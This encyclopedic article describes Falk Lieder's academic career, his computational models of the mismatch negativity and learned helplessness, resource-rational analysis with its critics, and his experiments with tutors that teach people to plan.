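# Falk Lieder: academic career, resource-rationality and research on moral decisions

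## Education, early brain models and academic posts

Falk Lieder is a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where he directs the Rational Altruism Lab. According to the lab's *UCLA Members* page, his most influential contribution is resource-rational analysis, a method he developed with the psychologist Tom Griffiths. Researchers who use it explain a mental process as the best use of limited cognitive resources in a given environment.

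The method grew out of an old dispute about what counts as a good decision. The classical yardstick is expected utility, the value of an option's possible outcomes, averaged by their probabilities. For an option a with outcomes o,

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o).

A coin toss that is worth 10 units of utility on heads and nothing on tails has an expected utility of 5, so anyone offered 6 units for certain instead should take them. People often fail such tests in regular ways. A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgment or choice from a stated standard of rationality. Psychologists trace many biases to heuristics, which are simple decision procedures that save time or effort by ignoring some information. Whether a bias is also a fault depends on the standard, since nobody has time to add up every outcome of every option. Bounded rationality is rationality judged in light of limited time,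 information and computing power, and most of Lieder's theory is an attempt to make that idea precise.

Lieder came to this work partly through computational psychiatry, which uses mathematical models of learning, perception and decision-making to explain mental illness. Researchers in this field model how a healthy brain might do a task, change one part of the model, and check whether it then behaves as patients do. Their conclusions are reliable only if the model of the healthy process is accurate and the task tests it well.

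### From school to Zurich

Lieder published his first article in 2006, while still at school. In it, he and L.-E. Petersen examined the effectiveness of written and graphic health warnings on cigarette packs. According to his curriculum vitae, he then earned two bachelor's degrees with distinction from the University of Osnabrück in 2010, one in cognitive science and the other in mathematics and computer science. Klaas Stephan, who builds mathematical models of brain activity, co-advised both theses, which dealt with how the brain processes sounds.

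Lieder continued this line of research at ETH Zurich, where he completed a master's degree in Neural Systems and Computation in 2012. His thesis advisors were Stephan and the Stanford cognitive scientist Noah Goodman. From October 2012 to July 2013 he was a research assistant in Stephan's Translational Neuromodeling Unit at the University of Zurich, where Quentin Huys supervised his work on models of decision-making and learning in depression. His papers from this period deal with either hearing or helplessness.

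### The mismatch negativity models

The mismatch negativity is an extra dip in voltage that the brain produces when a person hears the same tone several times and then a different one. It is strongest over the front and middle of the scalp and peaks 100 to 250 milliseconds after the change. Researchers record it with electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) and isolate it by subtracting the response to expected tones ("standards") from the response to unexpected ones ("deviants"). It appears even when the listener ignores the sounds. It tends to be weaker in people with schizophrenia, which gives psychiatrists a reason to find out what produces it.

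*The mismatch negativity* (Garrido, Kilner and colleagues, 2009) reviewed the explanations, two of which had received most of the attention. According to the adaptation hypothesis, neurons tuned to the repeated tone respond less and less, while neurons tuned to the new tone have not yet adapted. According to the model adjustment hypothesis, the auditory cortex holds a model of surrounding sounds, and the voltage dip reflects a revision of that model. Garrido and colleagues proposed uniting the two under predictive coding, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts its input and uses the errors to correct its predictions. Three of the review's four authors later wrote the 2013 papers with Lieder, so the tests came from people already sympathetic to one side.

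Most theories of the mismatch negativity made no numerical predictions, and researchers usually averaged over trials, which removed any sign of learning during the session. In *Modelling Trial-by-Trial Changes in the Mismatch Negativity*, Lieder, Daunizeau and colleagues (2013) turned five theories into 13 mathematical models that predicted the size of the response to each deviant. Their data came from an earlier experiment in which twelve volunteers heard 1,600 pure tones over 15 minutes while watching a cross on a screen for changes in brightness. The tones came in about 250 trains, and the frequency stayed constant within each train but changed from one train to the next. The first tone of a new train was the deviant and the sixth was the standard, so physically identical sounds could serve as both. The analysis excluded four volunteers because of recording artefacts and weak signals,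 leaving eight.

Every model has an internal state, a rule that updates the state after each tone, and a rule that converts the state into a voltage. In the change-detection models the state is simply the previous tone. The adaptation model has seven groups of neurons, one for each frequency in the experiment; a group's responsiveness decays with each repetition of its own tone and recovers while other tones play. The remaining nine models share a single imaginary listener, who sorts tones into categories and learns how long trains usually last and which tone tends to follow which. Exact Bayesian updating, meaning the revision of beliefs by the rules of probability, is intractable for such a listener. The listener therefore settles for an approximate belief q and adjusts it to minimise a quantity called free energy:

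F = E_q[−ln p(u, x, θ)] − H(q),

where u stands for the sounds, x for the hidden tone categories, θ for the regularities the listener has to learn, and H(q) for the entropy, or spread, of the belief. For given sounds, a lower F means a belief closer to the exact Bayesian answer. The nine models differ only in the part of this process that the electrodes register. It could be the prediction error, weighted by the listener's confidence. It could be surprise, which has no direction, or the revision of the listener's model.

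In a comparison that rewarded fit and penalised complexity, the nine Bayesian models as a group did better than the models of adaptation and change detection. The best single model linked the voltage to confidence-weighted errors about the tone's category, but its lead was small. When the team compared whole theories, model adjustment came first and prediction error second. The best model explained 2.3% of the variance in single-trial responses, about 6.5 times as much as a regression on the number of preceding standards, and this was statistically significant in each of the eight people. Such a low percentage is what one might expect of raw EEG.

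A second paper, *A Neurocomputational Model of the Mismatch Negativity* (Lieder, Stephan and colleagues, November 2013), addressed the shape of the wave by simulating three areas of cortex arranged in a hierarchy. The lowest, primary auditory cortex, has 50 frequency channels; the middle one tracks changes in loudness and pitch; and the highest, in the frontal lobe, predicts which pitch is coming. Predictions pass down the hierarchy, and the resulting errors pass back up. Each error signal is roughly the size of the error multiplied by the precision of the prediction it violates. A larger jump in pitch increases the error, while a rarer deviant increases the precision because the listener is more certain of hearing a standard. The simulated scalp voltage is a weighted sum of the error signals in the three areas.

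The team fitted the weights to recorded waveforms, and the simulated mismatch negativity then occurred at 164 milliseconds, compared with 166 in the recordings. Because the model had been fitted to those waveforms, predicting other laboratories' published results with the same weights was a better test. The model explained 93.6% of the variance in amplitude due to the size of the pitch change and 93.2% of the variance due to the deviant's rarity. These figures concern averages over many trials under a few conditions, so they do not conflict with the 2.3% for single trials. The model explained less of the variance in timing, 51.9%. In real listeners the response comes gradually earlier as the pitch change grows from 2.5% to 7.5%, whereas in the simulation it stayed at 195 milliseconds up to a change of 12.7% and had dropped to 125 by a change of 32%.

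Lieder and his co-authors concluded from this only that predictive coding can generate the mismatch negativity, and allowed that something else might too. In *The Adaptation Model Offers a Challenge for the Predictive Coding Account*, May (2021) argued that researchers had dismissed adaptation because they kept testing unrealistically simple versions of it. May simulated an auditory cortex whose synapses weaken briefly with use, and obtained mismatch responses even when the "deviant" was a missing sound, which many had thought adaptation could not explain. The adaptation model in Lieder's 2013 comparison, with its seven independent groups of neurons, was of the simple kind, and Lieder and his co-authors had noted a more developed version that they did not test. On the other side, the literature surveyed in *Time-resolved dynamic computational modeling of human EEG recordings* includes studies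 of touch, hearing and vision in which models of Bayesian learning did better than change detection, though few of the surveyed studies directly compared models from rival theories. Lieder's comparison therefore weakens the case for change detection and simple adaptation, but does not settle whether predictive coding explains the mismatch negativity better than modern adaptation models do.

### Learned helplessness as an inference

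The work with Huys began from a much older finding. In *Learned Helplessness*, Maier and Seligman (1976) describe how dogs given inescapable electric shocks later failed to learn to escape shocks in a different situation, where escape was possible. The cause was the lack of control, which experimenters can show with a "yoked" design in which one animal can end the shocks while its partner receives the same shocks but has no control over them. Psychologists have long used the resulting passivity as a model of depression.

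Animals that learn helplessness in one box can carry it over to another, even though shocks in one box are poor evidence about the other. In *Learned helplessness and generalization* (2013), Lieder, Goodman and Huys treated this transfer as a product of learning. An animal can learn from the same experience both what its actions achieve in that box and how much actions achieve in general. Every shock that arrives regardless of what the animal does lowers both estimates. In a new box, the animal has no local evidence yet and relies on the general estimate, so it initially expects little from trying to escape. If it rarely tries, it is unlikely to discover that this expectation is wrong.

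A related model in *Prospective and Pavlovian mechanisms in aversive behaviour* makes the same division between specific and generalised controllability and shows how to quantify it. Two simulated agents with identical parameters first spend time in a setting where a shock follows 90% of the time whatever they do, one for 500 trials and the other for 7,000. Both then move to a setting where pulling a chain averts the shock 90% of the time and any other action averts it only 10% of the time. The modellers expected the longer exposure to lower generalised controllability more, consistent with evidence that helplessness appears only after extensive experience without control.

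Belief in control should also affect how hard one thinks. In *Controllability and Resource-Rational Planning*, Lieder, Goodman and Huys (2013) noted that control limits how much better one strategy can be than another. Suppose the best plan beats the worst by an expected 2 units of reward. Deliberation can then gain at most 2 units, so if it uses time and effort worth 3 units, choosing at random is better. They modelled the choices of how much to compute and what to do as one sequential decision problem, and found that the optimal mental effort rises with perceived control. With low perceived control, the model reproduced the finding that people with major depression are less likely than others to repeat a choice that was rewarded or to avoid one that led to a loss. On this view, some of the apparent carelessness of depressed patients would be a sensible response to believing they have little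 control. The model also yielded predictions about reaction times.

Later evidence for a general belief about control is mixed. In *A task-invariant prior explains trial-by-trial active avoidance behaviour* (2025), researchers gave people two tasks in which a costly action might avert a bad outcome, and inferred from their choices how likely each person thought such actions were to succeed. The inferred belief was fairly stable across tasks and across two occasions, and more optimistic people also reported more positive feelings. This is close to what one would expect of a general belief about control. *Causal inference and learned helplessness* (2026) fits less well. Its participants manipulated changing variables in real time, and low practical control made them helpless whether or not they had understood the causal structure correctly. This suggests that experience of failure may produce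 much of the helplessness without detailed causal reasoning. The result is still compatible with the inference account, because a person can misunderstand a system and still correctly judge that they cannot control it.

A more serious difficulty is that helplessness may not be learned. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) contrasts the classical account with a rival on which passivity is the default response to prolonged shock, and an animal that can end the shocks learns to suppress it. In the supporting evidence, experimenters silenced part of rats' prefrontal cortex during shocks the rats could end. The rats still learned to end the shocks, but afterwards they were as passive as rats that had never had control, even though they had had no occasion to learn helplessness. A model of Lieder's type could accommodate this result by starting the animal with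 a low estimate of control under prolonged stress and letting successful escapes raise it.

### Berkeley, Tübingen and Los Angeles

Before his fellowship at the University of California, Berkeley, began in August 2013, Lieder was already working with the idea that a rational mind puts effort into thinking only when the benefit justifies it. His 2012 master's thesis was titled *Resource-Rational Probabilistic Inference*. That same year, he, Griffiths and Goodman published a conference paper on anchoring, the tendency of estimates to stay too close to their starting point. They argued that this error can be a reasonable trade-off for saving effort.

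Lieder completed his PhD in neuroscience at Berkeley in May 2018, with Griffiths as his advisor. His dissertation, *Beyond bounded rationality*, joined the theory to the practical aim of improving how people think. His curriculum vitae lists no postdoctoral post. In July 2018 he moved to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, Germany, to lead his own research group, the Rationality Enhancement Group. The institute describes its purpose as increasing humanity's "collective long-term well-doing", and much of its work went into software that teaches people to plan and decide. Lieder led the group until June 2023 and joined UCLA's psychology department as an assistant professor that July. There his research turned towards moral decisions.

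The largest grant listed in Lieder's curriculum vitae, €1.55 million under the regional AI research initiative Cyber Valley, funded the Tübingen group from 2018 to 2023. The US National Science Foundation gave $500,000 to a project on using game-like incentives to help people make more future-minded decisions. Griffiths was the principal investigator, and about €160,000 went to Lieder. A project with the psychologist Thorsten Pachur and others, on how people select decision strategies, brought in roughly €370,000. Two smaller Cyber Valley grants, of €231,970 and €174,895, funded work on machine-learning methods for improving decisions and on a training companion that gives people feedback on their thinking.

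Griffiths has been Lieder's closest collaborator on theory. Frederick Callaway, a co-author since the Berkeley years, worked with both of them on models of human planning and on computer-generated training, and the three have worked on a book, *The Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*, under contract with Princeton University Press. Goodman and Huys co-wrote the helplessness papers and the later articles on anchoring. Lieder's main collaborators on moral research are Vanessa Cheung and Maximilian Maier. According to his *Publication List*, by 2024 the three had written together on how people learn from the consequences of moral choices and on biases in large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots.

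Lieder won the $10,000 Robert J. Glushko Dissertation Prize in Cognitive Science in April 2020 for his Berkeley thesis. The Rational Altruism Lab's *Awards & Fellowships* page lists two mentoring awards for him in 2026, the J. Arthur Woodward Graduate Mentoring Award and the Research Week Faculty Mentor Award. It also lists an inaugural research fellowship from UCLA's Bedari Kindness Institute, which he shares with his doctoral student Glen Spiteri.

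## Resource-rational analysis: theory and mathematical models

Infinitely many mental mechanisms could produce any given behaviour, so psychologists need a way to narrow the search. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, proposed ruling out mechanisms using both knowledge of the brain's limits and assumptions about what the mind has to achieve. The researcher then looks for the mechanism that would serve a person best among those a brain could run. The article generalised the idea Lieder had been working on since 2012. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published it with 25 commentaries and a reply by Lieder and Griffiths.

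The standard of "best" comes from artificial intelligence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who later sat on Lieder's dissertation committee, helped develop the theory of bounded optimality. A program is bounded-optimal for a machine if no other program the machine could run would do better. Lieder and Griffiths applied this definition with the brain as the machine.

### The definition and the procedure

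For a brain B in an environment E, the resource-rational mind m* is

m* = argmax over m in M_B of 𝔼[ u(l_T) | E, A_t = m(l_t) ].

M_B is the set of minds the brain could support. T is the length of the person's life, which is unknown in advance, and l_T is the life history, the sequence of world states the person experiences up to T. At each moment t, the mind m takes the history so far, l_t, and chooses an action A_t. The function u assigns a value to a whole life history, 𝔼 averages that value over everything that might happen, and "argmax" picks the mind with the highest average. Slow thinking carries a penalty even without a separate term for it, because the world changes while the mind deliberates.

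Nobody can optimise over a whole lifetime, so Lieder and Griffiths divided life into episodes and asked which heuristic h a person should use in one of them:

h*(s₀, B, E) = argmax over h in H_B of 𝔼[u(result)] − 𝔼[cost(t_h, ρ, λ)].

H_B is the set of heuristics that the brain can execute. The starting point s₀ is what the person observes and already believes. The "result" is the judgment, decision or change of belief that the heuristic produces. The heuristic's cost depends on the time it takes (t_h), the mental resources it ties up (ρ) and the value those resources would have elsewhere (λ). Both averages depend on the heuristic, the starting point, the brain and the environment. A third version of the formula also averages over all the environments that fit the limited information i that a person has acquired through experience and evolution.

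People do not have to solve these equations. Evolution, childhood development and learning do most of the searching and leave the person with a simple rule. The researcher does have to solve them, and the article sets out five steps:

1. Describe the problem that some part of the mind solves, and its ideal solution.
2. Propose a class of procedures that the mind might use to approximate the solution, what they cost, and how much accuracy is worth.
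3. Find the procedure in that class with the best balance of accuracy and cost.
4. Compare its predictions with data.
5. If they differ, revise the assumed problem or the assumed limits and repeat. Stop when the assumptions are realistic enough, even if people still fall short of the model.

In their commentary, Richard Lewis and Andrew Howes pointed out that cognitively bounded rational analysis, a method they had published with colleagues in 2009, already had every step of the recipe except the instruction to repeat. Lieder and Griffiths did not dispute this in their reply, and they had listed several similar proposals under other names in the article. Their contribution is therefore better described as a synthesis, with a precise definition and a large body of models, than as a new principle.

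### Why people adjust too little

In Lieder's model of anchoring, the mind starts from a first guess, the anchor. It then repeatedly proposes a change to its current estimate and accepts or rejects the change at random, with probabilities that favour plausible values. The estimates would converge on the answer given by Bayesian inference if the mind had unlimited time, but they remain near the anchor if it stops early.

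A simplified example shows why stopping early can be sensible. Suppose the first guess is wrong by 100, each adjustment halves the error, and the total penalty is the remaining error plus a penalty for the time spent.

| Adjustments | Remaining error | Total cost at 5 per step | Total cost at 20 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 55 | 70 |
| 2 | 25 | 35 | **65** |
| 3 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 72.5 |
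| 4 | 6.25 | **26.25** | 86.25 |
| 5 | 3.125 | 28.125 | 103.125 |

When each step carries a penalty of 5, the best plan is to stop after four steps, with an error of 6.25. When the penalty is 20, the best plan is to stop after two, with an error of 25. Both estimates are still biased towards the anchor, but another step would add more penalty than the error it removed.

The model predicts that people will adjust less when the penalty for taking time is higher and more when the penalty for errors is higher. Lieder (2018), in *Beyond bounded rationality*, tested this in two experiments, one with anchors participants generated themselves and one with anchors the experimenters provided. Both experiments varied the two penalties separately and let people refine their estimates for as long as they liked. Adjustment changed as predicted with both penalties, whatever the source of the anchor. Because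 the experimenters set the penalties beforehand, this is better evidence than a model fitted to old data. It shows that people respond to the trade-off between time and error, but not that they stop adjusting at exactly the best point.

### Why extreme events come to mind

People also overestimate how often extreme events happen and give them too much weight in decisions, as in the fear of flying or the appeal of lotteries. Lieder's explanation, developed with the help of the Berkeley researcher Ming Hsu, is called utility-weighted sampling. It assumes that people judge an option by imagining a few of its possible outcomes. If they imagined outcomes as often as they really occur, they would usually overlook a rare disaster. Statisticians handle the same problem with importance sampling, in which they deliberately draw important cases too often and correct for it afterwards. For an estimate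 of this kind, the best frequency for simulating outcome o is

q(o) ∝ p(o) · |u(o) − ū|,

where p(o) is the outcome's real probability, u(o) its utility and ū the option's expected utility. Each simulated outcome then receives the weight w = p(o)/q(o), and the estimate is the weighted average, Σ w·u(o) / Σ w.

Suppose a gamble has a 1% chance of losing 1,000 and a 99% chance of gaining 10, and each unit of money is worth one unit of utility. Its expected utility is −10 + 9.9 = −0.1. For the loss, p(o)·|u(o) − ū| is 0.01 × 999.9 = 9.999, and for the gain it is 0.99 × 10.1 = 9.999. These values are equal, so the mind should simulate the loss half the time, 50 times its real frequency. A simulated loss then gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and a simulated gain 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. One simulation of each gives (0.02 × −1,000 + 1.98 × 10)/2 = −0.1, the correct expected utility.

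The correction works less well when a person imagines only a few outcomes. With two simulations, there is a one-in-four chance that both are losses, which gives an estimate of −1,000, and a one-in-four chance that both are gains, which gives an estimate of 10. The average estimate over all the possibilities is about −248, which is far too pessimistic. But sampling at the real frequencies has a worse flaw, because ten simulations would miss the loss about 90% of the time and the gamble would look like a sure gain. With utility-weighted sampling, ten simulations miss it about once in a thousand times. On this account, extreme events come to mind too easily because a person who can imagine only a few outcomes should include the ones that matter most.

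The formula for q contains ū, the quantity the person is trying to estimate, but a rough substitute can be enough. With zero in place of ū, the loss in this gamble still comes up just over half the time. Lieder applied the model to judgments of frequency, choices between gambles and high-stakes decisions on the television show *Deal or No Deal*.

Wei Ji Ma and Michael Woodford asked in their commentary whether such sampling models balance performance against the use of computational resources, as the general theory requires. Lieder and Griffiths replied that the anchoring model does so directly when it determines how many adjustments to make. Utility-weighted sampling has a fixed limit on the number of simulations, which they treated as a special case in which every available heuristic uses the same amount of computational resources.

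Evan Russek and colleagues, including Lieder's former supervisor Quentin Huys, saw a possible link to catastrophising in mental illness. But they noted that a process that is optimal for everyone cannot explain why only some people become ill. The reply suggested that people's mental resources and costs differ, and that some disorders may be systematic departures from resource-rationality. Both suggestions return to topics from Lieder's work in Zurich, but neither is yet a model of a particular disorder.

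### Deciding how to think

The anchoring model concerns how long to use one strategy. People usually have several strategies, so they also have to decide which one to use and when to stop. Making such decisions about how to think is called metareasoning. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes Lieder and Griffiths's 2017 model of strategy selection, in which a person observes features of the problem, picks a strategy and receives feedback. Someone who often sorts lists might learn that one method is quick for short lists and another for long ones. According to Lieder's dissertation, people gradually learn to predict how each strategy will perform and choose the one with the best trade-off between speed and accuracy. The experiments, some of which used sorting tasks, supported this account of metacognitive learning.

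That model begins with a list of known strategies. To find new ones, Lieder and his colleagues broke strategies into single mental steps. In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) described thinking as a Markov decision process, a standard way of writing down problems in which each action affects the options that follow. The states are beliefs and the actions are computations, plus a special action, ⊥, which stops the thinking. Each computation changes the belief and reduces the reward by λ. Stopping gives a reward equal to the expected utility of whatever action looks best at that point. Their running example is an emergency manager who has to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado and has time for only a few simulations of the damage. A heuristic is then a rule for choosing the next computation in each state of belief.

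The best rule chooses the computation with the highest value of computation, which is the expected improvement in the final decision from doing it and continuing optimally, minus the cost of all the thinking. Calculating this exactly is usually intractable. An older shortcut treats every computation as if it were the last. This can fail, as one of the paper's test problems shows. A person must predict which of two outcomes will occur, for a reward of 1 if right and −1 if wrong, and each piece of evidence costs λ. With no evidence, the expected reward is 0. The first piece raises the chance of being right to 2/3 and the expected reward to 1/3. A second piece either agrees with the first (probability 2/3), raising the expected reward to 1/2, or cancels it (probability 1/3), lowering the expected reward to 0. The average is still 1/3, so the shortcut stops after one piece. Looking further ahead,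 the person can plan to get a third piece if the first two disagree, which raises the average to 0.4 before costs. This plan is better than stopping after one piece whenever λ is below 0.05.

Callaway and colleagues estimated the true value from quantities that a computer can calculate cheaply:

VOC ≈ w₁·VOI₁ + w₂·VPI + w₃·VPI_sub − w₄·cost.

VOI₁ is the benefit of deciding right after the next computation, VPI is the benefit of knowing everything, and VPI_sub is the benefit of knowing everything relevant to that computation. The first three weights add up to 1 because the true benefit of further thought should lie between the benefits of a single step and of perfect information. The computer tries different weights in simulated problems and keeps those that earn the most after costs. In the prediction task, the resulting rule was at most 5.19% worse than the exact optimum and beat the shortcut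 by 20.3% on average.

Applying this work to human decisions revealed a heuristic that researchers had not described before. Participants chose between several bets and had to click on a table to reveal what each bet would pay for each colour of ball drawn from an urn. When stakes are low and one colour is far more likely than the rest, the heuristic checks only the payoffs for that colour and takes the first bet that pays enough. It combines satisficing (accepting the first good-enough option) with Take-The-Best (deciding on the most important piece of information alone). Lieder and Griffiths report that people in a follow-up experiment used it specifically in the kind of problem where it is optimal. Lieder estimated in his dissertation that human decision-making was on average at most 88% as resource-rational as it could be.

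Krueger, Callaway and colleagues, including Lieder, extended the test in *Identifying Resource-Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* (2024), with a far larger experiment and a wide range of decision environments. Their method rediscovered known heuristics and found new ones. People adapted their strategies to the environment and generally used their resources well, but did not always take full advantage of the environment's structure. The result identifies situations in which people could do better, which makes it more informative than a verdict of "rational" or "irrational". Lieder had already used automatic strategy discovery in the 2018 dissertation to build software that teaches planning.

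### The commentaries and the reply

A researcher who can choose the cognitive limits in a model after seeing the data can make almost any behaviour look optimal. Dobromir Rahnev gave the example of people who make too little use of probabilities they have been told. They may be deciding optimally with a distorted sense of probability, or deciding badly with a more accurate one, and a researcher cannot tell which from their choices alone. Rahnev argued that claims about human rationality require models whose limits are fixed in advance, which few papers use. Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs added that the theory assumes a different limit in every area, such as time in decisions and storage in memory, and proposed using a single measure of information capacity throughout.

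Lieder and Griffiths answered that time and memory are different limits, and that researchers must measure or test the limits they assume. They agreed with Rahnev that a successful model cannot prove people rational. They wrote that optimality is a device for finding good hypotheses, and that a model's success shows only that the device is useful. They had already conceded in the article that uncertainty about the limits can make the models hard to refute in practice. Individual models can fail, as the anchoring model would have if people had ignored the price of time, but it is hard to imagine a result that would refute the whole framework.

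In another commentary, Eric Mandelbaum and colleagues described a weight illusion involving one box of 250 grams and two of 30 grams. People who lift the heavy box alone and then all three together report that the single box feels heavier, which is impossible because the three include it. Lieder and Griffiths showed that a simple Bayesian model can reproduce the illusion if people expect densities and volumes within a certain range. This answers the claim that no rational model could, but they did not test whether people have those expectations. Mandelbaum and colleagues also cited religious believers whose faith grew stronger after they accepted evidence against it. Lieder and Griffiths replied only by pointing to existing models of polarisation, including one that Mandelbaum and colleagues had already argued does not fit such cases.

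Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus rejected optimality as a starting point. They called bounded optimality a "strategic retreat" from the claim that people are simply optimal, and listed behaviour that it seems unable to explain: drunk driving, fatal selfies, and parachutists forgetting to pull the ripcord. Lieder and Griffiths replied that a heuristic has to be good on average over all the situations a person is adapted to, so single disasters do not count against it. They added that choosing the perfect amount of thought every time would itself take more computation than a brain can manage. For failures of memory, they suggested that the mind may be adapted to ancestral environments more than to modern ones. The argument about averages is sound, but the appeal to ancestral environments is weaker because researchers can rarely measure what those environments demanded.

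The philosopher Matteo Colombo noted that the article presents resource-rationality both as a mere modelling method and as "a more realistic normative standard", and asked why anyone ought to meet that standard. Lieder and Griffiths replied that its authority comes from expected utility theory, since a resource-rational mind gets as much utility in the long run as its limits allow. Colombo had doubted that the usual arguments for expected utility apply in this case, and Lieder and Griffiths did not work through those arguments in their reply. They did accept that researchers should judge people relative to their own goals, limits and surroundings, and state exactly which norm they are applying.

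Colombo's questions are also relevant to ecological rationality, the theory associated with Gerd Gigerenzer that people do well by using simple heuristics suited to their environments. Under both this theory and resource-rationality, a heuristic can be better than a long calculation. Armin Schulz asked why, in that case, evolution should have favoured the optimum at all, when it might have produced minds that settle for "good enough". Lieder and Griffiths welcomed Schulz's proposal to ground the theory in the biological costs of thinking, and described resource-rationality as a non-standard version of ecological rationality. They add a method for deriving the heuristic from stated goals and costs, whereas researchers in Gigerenzer's tradition have mostly identified candidate heuristics and studied where they work. In the reply they also pointed out that their theory does not always favour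 shortcuts, since thousands of hours of careful thought can be resource-rational for someone who values accuracy highly enough.

### The 2026 book and recent uses

In February 2026, Princeton University Press published *The Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*, a 280-page book on the approach by Lieder, Callaway and Griffiths. Like the article, it starts by contrasting the ideal of maximising expected utility with the long lists of biases that psychologists have collected, and it offers resource-rational analysis as an alternative way to model the mind. Its main addition is to bring together work from more than a decade of papers for readers in psychology and AI.

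Some AI researchers now use resource rationality to evaluate language models. *$R^3$-Bench* (2026) gives models several problems with one shared budget, so effort spent on one leaves less for the others. In Lieder and Griffiths's formula, λ represents this opportunity cost. Five of the six leading models tested did substantive work on more than half of the problems. Only one of the six changed its strategy in a resource-rational way more than half the time, responding to new evidence and the remaining budget.

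## Experiments with tools that teach people to decide and plan

In Tübingen, Lieder tried to put resource-rational models to practical use. His project page *Cognitive Prostheses* describes the aim as technology that helps people overcome their cognitive limitations, decide better, learn faster and achieve their goals. Lieder called the wider programme Life Improvement Science. Its central idea is "well-doing", the deliberate pursuit of goals that benefit other people, as opposed to well-being, or how well one's own life is going. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Intelligent Cognitive Tutors* lists a talk at the programme's first conference, held in Tübingen in June 2021.

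Most of the group's experiments concerned more ordinary skills, such as planning ahead and starting unpleasant work. They used two approaches. A cognitive tutor teaches a better decision strategy by giving feedback on how a person decides. A "cognitive prosthesis" changes the situation so that a simple strategy works well, without trying to change the person's strategy.

### Making planning visible

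Lieder, Callaway and their collaborators designed a planning task, Mouselab-MDP, that makes people's thinking observable so that they can receive feedback on it. A participant steers a cartoon spider from the centre of a web to its edge. Each location on the way holds a gain or loss that stays hidden until the participant clicks on it, and each click carries a small fee or a short wait. Researchers can see from the clicks which consequences the participant considered, in what order, and when they stopped, and from the spider's moves what they decided.

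In 2022 the team published four preregistered experiments that used this approach to compare the planning of 777 people with the resource-rational model. The model treats each click as a mental step with a cost. The team compared it with 48 combinations of known heuristics, such as looking only a few steps ahead or abandoning a route after a large loss. They fitted each model to some of a person's trials and tested it on the rest, which penalises models that fit well only because they are flexible.

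In the first experiment, each location was equally likely to hold −10, −5, +5 or +10, and participants had to explore outwards from the start. They earned 0.92 points per trial less than the best possible score for their number of clicks, and 4.94 more than random clicking would have earned. The best strategy is usually to keep exploring the route that looks most promising, and people did so with 81.5% of their clicks. The resource-rational model best fit 45 of the 95 participants, and a version of this "best-first" heuristic best fit 41. People also stopped exploring for roughly the right reasons, but gave too little weight to how far the best route was ahead of the second best.

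The second experiment was a stronger test because it showed whether people change strategy when the environment changes. It placed the extreme values at the start of each route, at the end, or anywhere, and people's clicking shifted in the direction the model predicted. In the third, participants could click anywhere from the beginning. When the largest values lay at the end, they were most likely to look there first. When all locations were alike, 92.4% of their clicks followed on from a location they had already uncovered, compared with 75.5% for the model. This habit, which the model lacks, did little harm in that setting. It appeared again in the fourth experiment, in which participants planned a road trip by typing city names into a search box to find hotel prices. They broke the forward order in only 7.2% of searches, and did so more often when it was worthwhile.

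The resource-rational model predicted behaviour better than the heuristics in seven of the eight environments. This supports the claim that people adapt their planning to the problem, but the task makes planning easier than it usually is. Everything the participant has uncovered stays on the screen, every move succeeds, and the map is small. The experiments therefore cannot show how close to optimal people are when they have to hold a plan in their heads.

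### A tutor for planning

Metacognitive learning, in which people repeat the ways of thinking that have worked well, depends on good feedback. Outside the laboratory, feedback is often late or misleading, as when a careless investment happens to make money. In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022) built a tutor that supplies the missing feedback after every step of planning.

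They began with a version of the spider task in which short-sighted planning can lose many points. The first move gains or loses at most 4 points, the second at most 8, and the third either 24 or 48. Each click deducts 1 point. A computer then used resource-rational analysis to derive the best strategy, which is to inspect the end points first and, on finding a +48, go there without inspecting anything else. This is safe because the first two moves can change the total by at most 12, so a route ending in +48 yields at least 36, which is also the most that a route ending in +24 can yield.

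While the learner practises, the tutor scores each click, and also the decision to stop clicking, by

loss(b, c) = max Q(b, c′) − Q(b, c).

Here b is what the learner knows so far and c is the step they took. Q is the expected payoff, after fees, of taking that step and planning perfectly from then on, and the maximum is over all the steps c′ the learner could have taken. A perfect step has a loss of zero and brings no delay. After any other step, the learner waits 2 + a·loss seconds while the screen highlights the locations they should have inspected or tells them they should have stopped. The researchers set a so that moving without any planning caused a 42-second wait. A mistake with a quarter of that loss would therefore cause a wait of 2 + 40/4 = 12 seconds.

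Each experiment had two main control groups. One practised without feedback, and the other received feedback on its moves ("You should have gone left") but not on its planning. Everyone then took a test without feedback. In the scores below, 0 is the result of choosing a route at random and 100 is the result of optimal or nearly optimal planning.

| Test | People in the three groups | Feedback on planning | Feedback on moves | No feedback |
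|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same task | 151 | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| Longer flight-planning task | 297 | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
| Flight-planning task 24 hours later | 297, of whom 248 returned | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
| Task with no larger values at the end | 179 | 77.2 | 63.0 | 59.0 |
| Road trip | 710 | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 |

In the first experiment, learners who had worked with the tutor started from an end point on 97.7% of test trials, compared with 66.1% of those without feedback. This difference statistically accounted for the whole improvement, so people seem to have learned a particular strategy rather than simply tried harder. The strategy carried over to the flight task, which had a different story, had five steps instead of three and charged three times as much for information. It also lasted over a day's delay, the longest the experiments tested. Scores also rose in the task with no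 larger values at the end, where the best strategy is hard to describe. However, only 16.8% of the tutored learners' planning in that task resembled a sophisticated strategy close to the best one, up from 0.6% without feedback.

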